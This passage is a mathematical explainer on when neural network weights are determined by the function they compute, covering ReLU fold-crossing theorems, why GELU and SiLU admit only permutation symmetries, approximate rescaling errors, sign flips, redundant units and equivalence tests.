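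They use this to test whether a sample of inputs is enough to identify the weights locally. The test holds each hidden unit's largest outgoing weight fixed, which removes the freedom to rescale, and differentiates the outputs on the sample with respect to all the other weights and biases. If the rank of the resulting matrix equals the dimension of the surface, the only nearby weights that give the same outputs on the sample are rescalings. The test excludes a measure-zero set of weights, at which a unit is exactly at the threshold between on and off for one of the inputs. Someone trying to copy a network from its outputs could use the test to decide whether to make more queries. The test covers only nearby weights, so distant weights might still give the same outputs.

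### Theorems for deep networks

We can tell whether two deep networks are rescalings of each other by comparing their path products. It is a separate question whether two networks that compute the same function must have the same path products, and most of the theorems about this use the geometry of folds.

With two inputs, the folds of first-layer units are straight lines. A second-layer unit switches on where a piecewise linear function of the input crosses zero, so its fold is made of straight segments and can bend where it crosses a first-layer fold. The first-layer fold stays straight at the crossing, so we can tell which unit comes first. The size of the bend depends on the weight between the two units, because that weight controls how much the later unit's slope changes when the earlier unit switches on.

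Rolnick and Kording (2020), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, used these crossings to recover a network's weights from its outputs. Their theorem has two main conditions, as Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) restate it in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*. The fold of every unit must cross the fold of every unit in the neighbouring layers, and every change in which units are active must change the slope of the output. The crossing condition can fail on open sets of weights, although Rolnick and Kording, according to Stock and Gribonval, held that networks outside their assumptions have measure zero.

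Phuong and Lampert (2020, *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*) and Grigsby and colleagues proved that suitable weights exist in large families of architectures. Grillo and Montúfar extended this to nearly all architectures. The results differ in which alternative weight settings they rule out. The last column of the table follows Grillo and Montúfar's reading of the earlier papers.

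| result | architectures | identifiable weights | alternatives ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolnick and Kording | any in which the conditions can hold | those that satisfy the conditions | others that satisfy the conditions |
| Phuong and Lampert | input and hidden widths at least 2, never increasing with depth | an open set | generic weights |
| Grigsby and colleagues | no layer narrower than the input | a set of positive measure | others that satisfy Rolnick and Kording's conditions |
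| Grillo and Montúfar | input and hidden widths at least 2 | an open set | all weights |

None of these results covers almost all weights of a deep network. An open set or a set of positive measure can be a tiny part of weight space. The title of Grillo and Montúfar's paper, *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, means that most architectures have some identifiable weights, not that most weights are identifiable.

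Grillo and Montúfar also point to a gap in the construction by Grigsby and colleagues, which makes the folds of neighbouring layers cross. Every unit in a later layer can be inactive around a crossing. The output is then constant there, so the crossing cannot be detected from it. Their example has two inputs and three hidden layers of two units each.

### How the 2026 proof works

Grillo and Montúfar first prove that the geometric conditions depend only on the function, as long as the weights are generic. Four pieces of fold meet where two folds cross. If any part of the crossing is visible in the output, at least three of the pieces are, which is enough to tell which fold belongs to the earlier layer. So if one generic weight setting satisfies the conditions, every generic setting that computes the same function does too, and Rolnick and Kording's reconstruction applies to all of them. The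 reconstruction can leave the active sides of units in the last hidden layer undecided, but generic weights settle them because the cancellation needed to reverse them can't occur.

The second stage builds such a network in every architecture whose input and hidden widths are at least 2:

1. Choose n first-layer folds that are nearly parallel and don't meet inside a chosen region of input space. Turn one unit to face the opposite way from the rest, so that at least one unit is active everywhere in the region.
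2. Pick one point on each fold and compute the first layer's n activations at each point. These n vectors are linearly independent, so exactly one hyperplane in the space of activations passes through all of them.
3. A second-layer unit that switches on at this hyperplane has a fold that crosses all n first-layer folds. Give every second-layer unit a slightly different copy of the hyperplane, again with one unit facing the other way.
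4. Repeat for each further layer, inside a smaller region where the layers built so far act as a single linear map plus a constant.

Because some unit in each layer is always active in the original region, no later layer hides the crossings. Small changes to the weights preserve all these properties, so the construction gives an open set of weights.

The last stage rules out non-generic alternatives. Non-generic weights form a set of lower dimension, so the functions they compute do too. An open set of weights remains after we remove every setting that computes one of these functions. Any setting that computes the same function as a member of this open set must be generic, so by the first stage the two differ only by permutation and positive rescaling.

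The theorem also gives the dimension of the set of functions that such an architecture can compute, which equals the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units. It does not cover networks with a hidden layer of width 1. Everything after such a layer depends on a single number, so later folds can't cross in the required way. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some of these networks have no identifiable weights.

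### When extra equivalences appear

If all inputs are allowed, a first-layer unit with nonzero incoming weights is active for some of them. A unit in a second ReLU layer may be inactive for every input, because it receives the outputs of other ReLU units, which can't be negative. If its incoming weights and bias are all negative, it always outputs zero. Small changes to its incoming weights then have no effect on the network's function, and its outgoing weights can take any values. The weights for which this happens fill an open set, so they have positive measure.

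Two units in neighbouring layers can also fail to interact even though each is active for some inputs. In the example network, p is active only for x > 1 and r only for x < 0. The weight from p to r is −2, but −7 or 0 would give the same function. A positive weight would change the function, because r would become active for large x. With −7, the product along x → p → r → y changes from −6 to −21. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different path products, even though rescaling never changes them.

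The fold of p isn't identifiable here either. Both r and s are off for x between 0 and 2, so the output stays at zero when p switches on at x = 1. We can move this fold to x = 1.5 by changing p's bias from −1 to −1.5 and s's bias from 0 to 0.5. The change to s compensates for p's smaller output wherever s is active. Each of these two freedoms removes one dimension, so the function depends locally on 7 numbers instead of 9. The matrix in Bona-Pellissier and colleagues' test can't have rank higher than 7, however many inputs we add.

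*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows when a first-layer fold is fixed in a network with two hidden layers. The result assumes generic weights, at least two inputs and at least two first-layer units. If some second-layer unit is active at even one point of the fold, every generic weight setting that computes the same function has that fold. Otherwise, the fold is hidden and may be free to move. For what it calls bottleneck architectures, the paper also describes all the weights that compute the same function as a given generic network. This gives a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two weight settings are equivalent.

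Grigsby and colleagues describe another source of freedom. If all the activation vectors that reach a layer lie in a subspace, adding a vector perpendicular to that subspace to a unit's incoming weights doesn't change the unit's output. This happens in transformers with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean, so its outputs sum to zero before the learned gains and shifts are applied. Adding the same number to all of a unit's weights on those outputs then leaves its pre-activation unchanged, whatever the activation function.

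Grillo and Montúfar prove that these freedoms can arise even when a network has no units to spare. They add two units with positive incoming weights and biases to the last hidden layer. Both units are always active, so they compute a linear function plus a constant. Multiplying their incoming weights and biases by any 2 × 2 matrix close to the identity therefore leaves the network's function unchanged, provided the inverse matrix is applied to their outgoing weights. The matrix has four free entries, two of which correspond to ordinary rescaling, so there are two extra dimensions of equivalent weights. For an open set of such networks, no network with fewer units in some hidden layer and no more in the others can compute the same function. The result requires at least two hidden layers, at least four units in the last one, and width at least 2 in every other layer, including the output.

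Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct networks in which every pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the whole network is not, so checking a network one pair of layers at a time isn't enough to rule out extra equivalences.

### How common the extra equivalences are

Grigsby and colleagues estimated how often extra equivalences occur in randomly initialised networks. For each network they approximated the *functional dimension*, the number of independent ways small weight changes can alter the function. If this is less than the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units, some continuous weight changes other than rescaling also leave the function unchanged. Their results suggest that the probability that a network has no extra equivalences falls towards 0 as networks get deeper and rises towards 1 as the input dimension and the widths increase together.

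A simple calculation for dead units shows one reason width helps. If each weight and bias is independently equally likely to be positive or negative, a second-layer unit with n inputs has only negative weights and a negative bias, and is therefore dead, with probability 1/2^(n+1). This probability is one in eight for n = 2 and one in 2,048 for n = 10. It is only a lower bound on the probability of a dead unit, since a unit with some positive weights can also stay off for every input.

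These measurements may not hold for trained networks, because they describe networks at initialisation and training can switch units off or bring them back. Functional dimension also misses equivalent weight settings that are isolated from each other, since no small change connects them. Grillo and Montúfar list the volume of the identifiable set as an open problem. They add that proving more weights identifiable will probably require weaker conditions than having every pair of folds in neighbouring layers cross.

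## Why does GELU allow only permutations, and how close is it to ReLU?

In a ReLU layer, positive rescaling can change the length of any unit's incoming weight vector without changing the network's function. A GELU layer lacks this symmetry because multiplying GELU's input by a nonzero factor other than 1 does not simply multiply its output by a constant. Members of the intertwiner group are monomial matrices, so it is enough to check one unit: if GELU(λx) = μ·GELU(x) for every x, with λ and μ nonzero, then λ = 1.

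### The proof

Godfrey and colleagues prove this from the formula GELU(x) = xΦ(x), where Φ is the normal distribution function:

1. The condition reads λxΦ(λx) = μxΦ(x). Dividing by λx gives Φ(λx) = cΦ(x), where c = μ/λ is the same for every x.
2. Φ is always positive, so c is positive.
3. If λ were negative, the left side would fall as x grows while the right side rises. So λ is positive.
4. As x goes to infinity, Φ(λx) and Φ(x) both approach 1, so c = 1.
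5. Now Φ(λx) = Φ(x) for every x. The left side is the distribution function of a normal variable with standard deviation 1/λ, and the right side is that of one with standard deviation 1. They agree only if λ = 1, and then μ = 1 too.

The same steps work for SiLU, which is x·s(x), where s is the logistic function. Like Φ, s is positive and increasing and approaches 1, so steps 1 to 4 give s(λx) = s(x). Since s never takes the same value twice, λ = 1.

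Rescaling also fails near zero, where GELU(x) is close to x/2 + x²/√(2π) and SiLU(x) is close to x/2 + x²/4. Multiplying x by λ multiplies the linear term by λ and the quadratic term by λ². A single factor μ can match both only if λ = λ², which again means λ = 1. This argument also applies to the tanh approximation of GELU that some libraries use, because it has the same first two terms.

Most activations lack the rescaling symmetry. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) classifies 21 scalar activations from JAX, a numerical computing library. Of these, only ReLU, leaky ReLU and the identity allow positive rescaling.

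### A trainable slope brings rescaling back

The proof for SiLU assumes that the slope inside the logistic function is fixed. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, ran an automated search over formulas and found Swish, x·s(βx), whose slope β can be trained along with the weights. For any c > 0,

(cx)·s((β/c)(cx)) = c·x·s(βx).

If we multiply a Swish unit's incoming weights and bias by c, and divide both β and its outgoing weights by c, the network's function stays the same. For example, a unit with pre-activation 2 and β = 1 outputs 1.762. With c = 3, the pre-activation is 6 and β is 1/3, so the unit outputs 5.285, three times as much, and dividing the outgoing weights by 3 cancels the increase. If β can be negative, c can be too. *Noether* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2021) includes Swish among the activations whose symmetries give conservation laws for training.

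Choosing c = β turns any such unit into an ordinary SiLU unit with incoming weights βw, bias βb and outgoing weights a/β. Giving each unit its own trainable slope therefore adds almost nothing to what an MLP can compute (except a linear unit, when β = 0), though it may affect training. In one image classifier, Ramachandran and colleagues found trained slopes spread between 0 and 1.5, with a peak near 1. In an MLP, a slope of 0.5 would mean little by itself, because doubling the incoming weights and bias could offset it. If all the units in a layer share one slope, they must also share one factor c.

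A fixed slope matters for batch normalisation because some libraries omit its learned gain by default. This is harmless before ReLU, where the next layer's weights can supply the same scale, but Ramachandran and colleagues warn that the default is wrong for Swish.

### How large the error is

GELU's slope is fixed, and rescaling a unit has the same effect as changing that slope, since GELU(λx)/λ = xΦ(λx). This function approaches ReLU as λ grows and x/2 as λ shrinks towards zero.

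Godfrey and colleagues measure the failure by the root-mean-square error

ξ(λ) = √E[(GELU(λX) − λ·GELU(X))²],

where X is a standard normal variable. They chose this distribution because pre-activations are roughly standard normal, especially after batch normalisation. For large λ, ξ(λ) grows in proportion to λ, with a slope of about 0.127.

Rescaling divides the unit's outgoing weight by λ, so the error that reaches the output is ξ(λ)/λ times the original outgoing weight. Integrating the formula numerically gives the values below. The last column compares the error with the root-mean-square size of GELU(X), which is 0.652.

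| λ | ξ(λ) | ξ(λ)/λ | relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.352 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.137 | 21% |
| 1.1 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.177 | 0.088 | 14% |
| 10 | 1.26 | 0.126 | 19% |

The slope of 0.127 is the root-mean-square gap between GELU and ReLU, because a GELU unit with a very large λ behaves almost like a ReLU unit. The relative error therefore levels off at about 19% for large factors. Shrinking the weights causes a larger relative error, which rises towards 64% as λ goes to zero because the unit loses its nonlinearity, even though ξ(λ) also goes to zero.

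Part of the error is a constant shift, which the layer's output bias can cancel. Doubling raises the unit's average output by 0.075 per unit of outgoing weight. Subtracting this shift reduces the error from 0.088 to 0.047.

*Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) tested rescaling on small MLPs that classify handwritten digits, using factors of e (about 2.72) and 1/e. In ReLU networks, the largest change in any output was around 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. In GELU networks, the largest change averaged 0.92 across seeds and stages of training. The training targets were 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others, so a change of this size can turn a right answer into a wrong one. These figures are for the worst-case input, whereas ξ measures a typical error.

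### Where rescaling nearly works

The error from treating GELU as ReLU depends on the size of the pre-activations. GELU is below ReLU by |x|Φ(−|x|), which is never more than 0.17 and is only 0.004 at x = ±3. SiLU approaches ReLU more slowly, with a gap of 0.142 at x = ±3 and a maximum gap of 0.278. For Swish, xσ(βx), *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) gives the minimum as about −0.278/β, so a larger β makes the minimum shallower.

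The next table shows the effect of doubling a GELU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights, for pre-activations drawn from normal distributions with mean zero.

| standard deviation of the pre-activations | relative error |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.5% |

Rescaling nearly preserves the function at both ends of the table. When the pre-activations are large, most of them fall where GELU is almost the same as ReLU. When they are small, the unit is almost linear, and a linear unit can be rescaled by any nonzero factor.

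If all the units in a layer are nearly linear, many more weight changes nearly preserve its function, because a linear layer allows any invertible matrix M. Take two units with outgoing weights 3 and 2, and let M have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which is not in the intertwiner group of ReLU or GELU. Applying M to the pre-activations and M⁻¹ to the outgoing weights changes those weights to 3 and −1.

| original pre-activations | GELU output before | GELU output after | ReLU output before | ReLU output after |
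|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.02, −0.01) | 0.02056 | 0.02008 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| (2, −1) | 5.546 | 2.683 | 6 | 3 |

When pre-activations are small, the GELU output changes by about 2%, while the ReLU output halves. ReLU has its corner exactly at zero, so it is no closer to linear on a small scale than on a large one. A GELU layer can therefore have approximate symmetries that a ReLU layer doesn't.

Trained units can fall between the two extremes. Ramachandran and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 image classifier with Swish and found that a large share of its pre-activations lay between −5 and 0, where Swish dips below zero.

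Larger weights make a GELU network behave more like a ReLU network. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls GELU and SiLU MLPs *near-homogeneous*. If we multiply all the weights and biases of such an MLP with one hidden layer by r and divide its output by r², the result approaches the ReLU network with the original weights as r grows. The paper also proves that under an exponential loss, once a network separates the training data well enough, gradient descent makes the weights grow without bound. But they grow only like a power of the logarithm of training time, so a network trained for a realistic time may stay far from the ReLU limit. The theory excludes normalisation layers and softmax attention, so it doesn't cover standard transformers.

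### What an approximate symmetry allows

If a GELU unit's pre-activations have a standard deviation of 10, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes its contribution by about 0.5%. The function still determines the length of the incoming weight vector, but only through small differences in output. If two networks behave almost alike and one has a unit like this with twice the incoming length, that difference is weak evidence that the units do different things. When matching units between two networks, it can therefore make sense to compare the directions of their weights or correlate their activations, since both methods ignore scale.

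Rescaling the weights of a GELU MLP changes its function, even though GELU is close to ReLU. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) proposes a training method that periodically equalises the sizes of paired weight matrices. The method rescales these matrices in a ReLU MLP but, for this reason, leaves them alone in a GELU MLP.

Unlike exact symmetries, approximate ones don't form a group, because their errors can accumulate. With standard normal pre-activations, increasing a unit's incoming weights by 10% causes a 2.5% error. Seven such steps almost double the weights and raise the error to about 13%.

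There is often no natural cutoff between weight changes that are approximate symmetries and those that aren't. Lanzillotta and Hofmann looked for directions in which changing one layer's weights had no first-order effect on the outputs for 10,000 training images. In well-trained ReLU networks, these directions made up 16–64% of the dimensions of the second and third layers. In GELU networks they found no clearly separated set of exact directions, but a similarly large set appeared once they allowed a small effect on the outputs. The size of that set depends on how large an effect is allowed, and the same directions may affect the outputs more on other data. Anyone who relies on an approximate symmetry therefore has to state a tolerance and a set of inputs, and measure the error on those inputs.

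### What the weights of a GELU unit determine

Consider one GELU unit with incoming length 1 and outgoing weight 2, and another with incoming length 2 and outgoing weight 1. Far into their active sides, both outputs rise by 2 for each unit of distance. With ReLU and matching folds, the two units would be identical. With GELU, three features of the weights have separate effects:

- **The incoming length sets how sharply the unit turns on.** The pre-activation goes from −2 to 2 over a distance of 4 in the first unit and 2 in the second.
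- **The outgoing weight sets the depth of the dip.** GELU's lowest value is −0.17, so the dip is 0.34 deep in the first unit and 0.17 in the second.
- **The bias sets where the turn happens, given the incoming weights.** In a ReLU unit only the ratio b/|w| has a meaning, but here b and |w| each have a definite value.

Whereas positive rescaling leaves one number per ReLU unit undetermined, the intertwiner group of GELU leaves only the order of the units undetermined.

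Theiss and colleagues work out the corresponding invariants, allowing for duplicate units and for sign flips that involve several units at once. For GELU and SiLU, the invariants depend on the incoming vector itself (including the bias), up to sign, and not just on its direction as for ReLU. They also depend on the total outgoing weight of the units that share the vector.

This difference matters when researchers compare networks by their hidden activations. A common method builds a table for each network of the inner products between activation vectors for every pair of inputs, then compares these tables. In a ReLU network, scaling up one unit by a large factor can make it dominate the table without changing the function. Permuting units leaves the table unchanged, so a function-preserving change to a GELU layer can alter the table only if it lies outside the intertwiner group.

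## Which function-preserving changes does the intertwiner group miss?

GELU's intertwiner group contains only permutations, but some GELU layers have further symmetries. Take two layers with two inputs, three hidden units and one output:

- f(x) = GELU(x_1) + GELU(x_2) + GELU(−x_1 − x_2)
- g(x) = GELU(−x_1) + GELU(−x_2) + GELU(x_1 + x_2)

They compute the same function. At x = (1, 2), for example:

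| layer | unit 1 | unit 2 | unit 3 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.8413 | 1.9545 | −0.0040 | 2.7918 |
| g | −0.1587 | −0.0455 | 2.9960 | 2.7918 |

The incoming weight vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) in f, and (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 1) in g. No vector appears in both lists, so no permutation turns one layer into the other.

The layers agree because GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z, so negating a unit's pre-activation z lowers its activation by z. Negating the pre-activations of all three units of f lowers the output by x_1 + x_2 + (−x_1 − x_2), which is zero.

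The change multiplies the pre-activations by A = −I. For A to belong to the intertwiner group, some matrix B would have to satisfy σ(−z) = Bσ(z) for every vector z of three numbers. The layer itself needs much less, for two reasons:

- **Its pre-activations don't fill the space.** In f they always sum to zero, so they stay on a plane. In general, a layer with d inputs and n > d hidden units has pre-activations that fill at most d of the n dimensions, for example 768 of 3,072.
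- **Its outgoing weights use only some combinations of the activations.** The flip preserves the sum of the three activations, and f outputs nothing else. If the third outgoing weight were 2, the same flip would change the output at (1, 2) from 2.788 to 5.788.

### Sign flips

The flip in the example works for any activation of the form σ(z) = e(z) + mz, where e is even, meaning e(−z) = e(z). Theiss and colleagues call such activations *even-linear*. ReLU, GELU, SiLU and softplus are even-linear with m = 1/2. Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues identified this "covert symmetry" of even-linear activations in *Expand-and-Cluster* (2024).

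We can negate the incoming weights and biases of a set of units and adjust the output bias without changing the function if Σ a_i w_i = 0 over the set, the same condition as for reversing ReLU units. With several outputs, this sum is a matrix, and every entry must be zero.

Randomly drawn weights satisfy this equation with probability zero, but a layer with few inputs and outputs can have many approximate solutions. Suppose a layer has 100 units, two inputs and one output, and the entries of a_i w_i follow a standard normal distribution. Of its roughly 10³⁰ sets of units, about 10⁸ have a sum within 10⁻¹⁰ of zero in both coordinates. Flipping any of these sets barely changes the output. In a transformer layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, all 589,824 entries of the sum would have to be near zero, and by the same estimate no set meets this condition.

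The sigmoid and tanh allow a different flip. Both have the form σ(z) = c + o(z), where o is odd, so σ(−z) = 2c − σ(z). We can therefore negate a single unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight, and add 2c times the old outgoing weight to the output bias (or to the biases of the next layer). For tanh, c = 0, so the bias doesn't change and the intertwiner group already includes the flip. For the sigmoid, c = 1/2, and the intertwiner group does not include the flip because its definition has no constant term. For example, a sigmoid unit with pre-activation 1 and outgoing weight 3 contributes 2.193 to the output. After the flip it contributes −0.807, and adding 3 to the output bias restores the total.

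Shifting a unit's bias can also preserve the function. Zhang (2024), in *Linear Independence of Generalized Neurons and Related Functions*, points out that if units have activation e^z and the same incoming weights, their outputs are constant multiples of each other whatever their biases. Raising such a unit's bias by t multiplies its activation by e^t, and dividing its outgoing weights by e^t cancels the change.

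### Redundant units

Three further kinds of symmetry work for any activation, but only when a layer has redundant units:

- **Duplicate units** have the same incoming weights and bias. Only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so we can move weight from one to another.
- **Cancelling units** have the same incoming weights and bias, and their outgoing weights sum to zero. We can change the shared incoming weights and bias freely. A single unit with outgoing weight zero is the simplest case.
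- **Constant units** have zero incoming weights, so they always contribute a·σ(b). The output bias can offset any change to a or b.

These changes are continuous, even in a GELU layer. *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (Luo, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) describes an example in which two exponential units with two inputs must reproduce a single unit. The solutions form a line when both units copy its incoming weights and their outgoing weights add up to its outgoing weight. They form a plane when one unit copies it exactly and the other has outgoing weight zero and any incoming weights. The line meets the plane where the second unit has the same incoming weights as the first and outgoing weight zero.

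Because these pieces meet, one spare unit is enough to carry out a permutation gradually. Suppose unit 3 has outgoing weight zero and we want to exchange units 1 and 2:

1. Move unit 3's incoming weights and bias to those of unit 1, then transfer unit 1's outgoing weight to unit 3.
2. Unit 1 is now spare. Move it to unit 2's incoming weights and bias, then transfer unit 2's outgoing weight to it.
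3. Unit 2 is now spare. Move it to unit 3's incoming weights and bias, then transfer unit 3's outgoing weight to it.

The function stays the same throughout. Permutations therefore connect isolated points of the fibre only if the layer has no spare unit.

Even-linear activations such as GELU allow another continuous family of weight changes. Two GELU units with opposite incoming weights and biases and outgoing weights a and −a together compute a(GELU(z) − GELU(−z)) = az, which is linear in z. We can therefore multiply the incoming weights and biases of both units by any nonzero c and divide their outgoing weights by c, although neither unit allows this alone. If a layer contains K such pairs, any invertible K × K matrix can mix them, just as in a layer without an activation function.

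### Recovering a network from its outputs

Martinelli and colleagues used a catalogue of these redundant units to recover the weights of one network, the teacher, by training others to imitate it. A student of the teacher's own size tends to get stuck at a high loss, whereas a student four times as wide reliably reaches almost zero loss. But the wide student also contains redundant units. The method separates them from the teacher's units in three steps:

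1. Train several wide students on inputs labelled by the teacher.
2. Pool the hidden units of all the students and cluster them by the distance between their incoming weight vectors.
3. Discard clusters that are small or poorly aligned, and treat each remaining cluster as one unit of the teacher.

This works because every successful student must contain the teacher's units, while the redundant units differ from student to student. The method recovers each incoming weight vector up to sign or scale, depending on the activation. In tests on trained shallow and deep networks, it recovered the weights in networks whose layers were less than 10% wider than the teacher's. The study also used 150 synthetic problems to chart which teachers are easy to identify. Martinelli and colleagues add that nobody had shown that any such method works at large scale.

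The claim that every successful student contains the teacher's units depends on a 2021 theorem by Şimşek and colleagues. The theorem assumes units without biases, unlimited data, and an activation with infinitely many nonzero even and odd derivatives at zero. GELU doesn't meet the last condition, because its only nonzero odd derivative at zero is the first. Martinelli and colleagues extended the catalogue to GELU and other common activations but, as Theiss and colleagues note, did not prove it complete.

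More weight changes are also possible if the layer's outputs only have to stay the same on a finite dataset. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, show how to change most of a layer while preserving its outputs on k inputs, where k is less than the number of hidden units. They choose k units whose activations on those inputs form an invertible matrix, change all the other units freely, and solve for the outgoing weights of the chosen k. In a layer without biases, with d = 768 and n = 3,072, this method leaves about 3.2 million of the 4.7 million weights free when k = 1,000. Most of these changes alter the function on other inputs, so a student can fit such a dataset perfectly without containing the teacher's units.

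### A test for equivalence

Theiss and colleagues turned the catalogue into a test. Two networks with one hidden layer count as *symmetry-equivalent* if a finite sequence of the catalogued changes leads from one to the other, possibly through wider networks. The test replaces the search for such a sequence with a short calculation. For GELU or SiLU:

1. Put units in the same class if their incoming weights and biases are equal or exactly opposite. Leave constant units aside.
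2. Add up the outgoing weights in each class.
3. Compute the remainder, which is half the sum of a_i(w_i·x + b_i) over the non-constant units, plus the contributions of the constant units and any output bias.

The networks are symmetry-equivalent if and only if their remainders are the same function and their totals match for every class, where a missing class has a total of zero.

In the opening example, f and g have the same three classes, each with a total of 1, and both remainders are zero. If we flip only the first unit of f, the totals still match, but the remainder becomes −x_1, so the new network isn't equivalent to f.

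Other activations need different classes and totals:

| activation | units in one class | total for the class | remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU, SiLU, softplus | equal or opposite (w, b) | sum of a_i | linear function plus a constant |
| tanh, sigmoid | equal or opposite (w, b) | sum of a_i, with a minus sign for opposite units | constant |
| ELU, Mish | equal (w, b) | sum of a_i | constant |
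| ReLU, leaky ReLU | proportional (w, b) | sum of a_i times the length of (w_i, b_i) | linear function plus a constant |

Theiss and colleagues prove that matching totals and remainders are sufficient by combining the second network with a copy of the first whose outgoing weights are negated. This combined network computes zero, and its units divide into removable groups. When they add it to the first network, each original unit cancels its negated copy, leaving only the second network.

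The test is exact for the catalogued changes, but two networks can fail it and still compute the same function. Theiss and colleagues say that they don't claim to describe the whole fibre, and ReLU6, min(6, max(0, z)), shows why. It is neither even-linear nor odd plus a constant, so the test treats it like ELU. But Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, give an identity for a clipped ReLU that, rescaled to ReLU6, reads

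ReLU6(z) = ½ ReLU6(2z) + ½ ReLU6(2z − 6).

At z = 4, the right side is 3 + 1 = 4. We can therefore replace one unit with two others that have different incoming weights, and repeat this indefinitely. Under the test, these networks would count as inequivalent.

To show that the test misses nothing for a given activation, we need a theorem that rules out further identities of this kind.

### Theorems for tanh

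For tanh networks without redundant units, permutations and sign flips are the only symmetries. According to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, Sussmann proved a theorem of this kind in 1992 for networks with one hidden layer. In 1994, Fefferman proved a version for deep networks by extending the function to complex inputs, where the positions of its singularities determine the depth, the widths and the weights.

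Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, restate Fefferman's conditions:

1. Every bias is nonzero, and no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value.
2. Every weight is nonzero.
3. The ratio of two weights leaving the same unit is never a fraction p/q with q at most 100D², where D is the number of units in the receiving layer.

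Only a set of measure zero violates these conditions, but that set includes every network with a missing connection or a zero bias. The theorem also excludes every network that has a layer of 410 or more units and stores its weights in the standard 32-bit format, because such a network fails the third condition. This format stores each weight as an integer times a power of two, and the integer is less than 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. For any two nonzero weights, at least one of the two ratios between them is therefore a fraction with a denominator below 2²⁴, which is smaller than 100D² in a layer of that size.

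Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020) show how to find every network that computes the same function as a given one, for tanh and a class of similar activations. They start from identities in which a weighted sum of shifted and rescaled copies of the activation is constant, such as tanh(z) + tanh(−z) = 0. Applying these identities inside a network produces other networks with the same function. Vlačić and Bölcskei prove that this procedure finds all such networks if the identities can simplify every network that computes zero everywhere, and that this condition holds for tanh-type activations.

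### GELU and SiLU

None of these theorems covers GELU or SiLU, and other results for smooth activations also exclude them. The survey by Zhao and colleagues lists two from the 1990s, one by Albertini and Sontag and one by Kůrková and Kainen. More recent work by Luo and colleagues and by Zhang studied when hidden units are *linearly independent*, meaning that a weighted sum of them is zero everywhere only if all the weights are zero.

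| result | condition on the activation | why GELU and SiLU fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Albertini and Sontag | second derivative is zero at 0 | it is 0.80 for GELU and 0.5 for SiLU |
| Kůrková and Kainen | approaches constants at both ends | both grow without limit |
| Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2020 | tanh-type | σ(z) − σ(−z) = z isn't constant |
| Luo and colleagues | infinitely many odd and even terms in its power series | the only odd term is z/2 |
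| Zhang, units with biases | some derivative is even, decays fast and is never zero | the second derivative is zero at ±1.41 for GELU and ±2.40 for SiLU |

Without the condition used by Luo and colleagues, units without biases can be dependent even when their incoming weights differ. The opening example shows this for GELU, since f − g is zero everywhere but is a sum of six units with different incoming weights. Luo and colleagues also note that shifting a non-polynomial analytic activation sideways by almost any amount makes it satisfy the condition. For instance, if every unit computed GELU(w·x + 0.1), the flip would fail because the flipped units would need a shift of −0.1.

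The introduction to Zhang's paper lists Swish among the activations covered, but Swish fails the paper's stated condition for units with biases because of the zeros of its second derivative. Zhao, Walters and colleagues write that the symmetries of most architectures other than tanh and ReLU networks are an open question.

For one hidden layer, though, a short argument answers it for GELU. Suppose a weighted sum of GELU units equals a linear function plus a constant, no unit has zero incoming weights, and no two units have equal or opposite incoming weights and biases. Then every outgoing weight must be zero:

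1. Move along a line x = tv. For almost every direction v, the units remain distinct, and unit i has pre-activation s_i t + b_i, where s_i = w_i·v is not zero.
2. Differentiate twice with respect to t. The linear function disappears, and unit i contributes a_i s_i² h(s_i t + b_i), where h(z) = (2 − z²)e^(−z²/2)/√(2π). Since h is even, we can make every s_i positive by changing the signs of s_i and b_i together.
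3. Let t grow. The unit with the smallest s_i decays most slowly, and if several share that s_i, the one with the smallest b_i does. All the other terms become negligible beside it, yet the total is zero, so its outgoing weight must be zero.
4. Remove that unit and repeat.

Zhang uses the same comparison of growth rates for activations such as e^(−z²). That comparison fails for SiLU, because units with the same s_i decay at the same exponential rate, but Fefferman's approach works. SiLU becomes infinite at z = iπ, so unit i has a singularity at t = (iπ − b_i)/s_i. The units with the largest s_i have the singularities closest to the real line, each in a different place. No other unit can cancel these singularities, so the outgoing weights of those units must be zero, and we can again remove the units and repeat the argument.

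Applying this argument to the difference between two networks shows that the test by Theiss and colleagues describes the whole fibre for GELU and SiLU networks with one hidden layer. With generic weights, every unit has its own class, so an equivalent layer of the same width must contain exactly one unit from each class, with the same outgoing weight. Apart from reordering the units, the only possible change is to flip a set of them, which preserves the function only if Σ a_i w_i = 0 over that set. Generic weights never satisfy this condition. A generic GELU or SiLU layer is therefore identifiable up to permutation, so the intertwiner group misses no function-preserving changes, as with ReLU.

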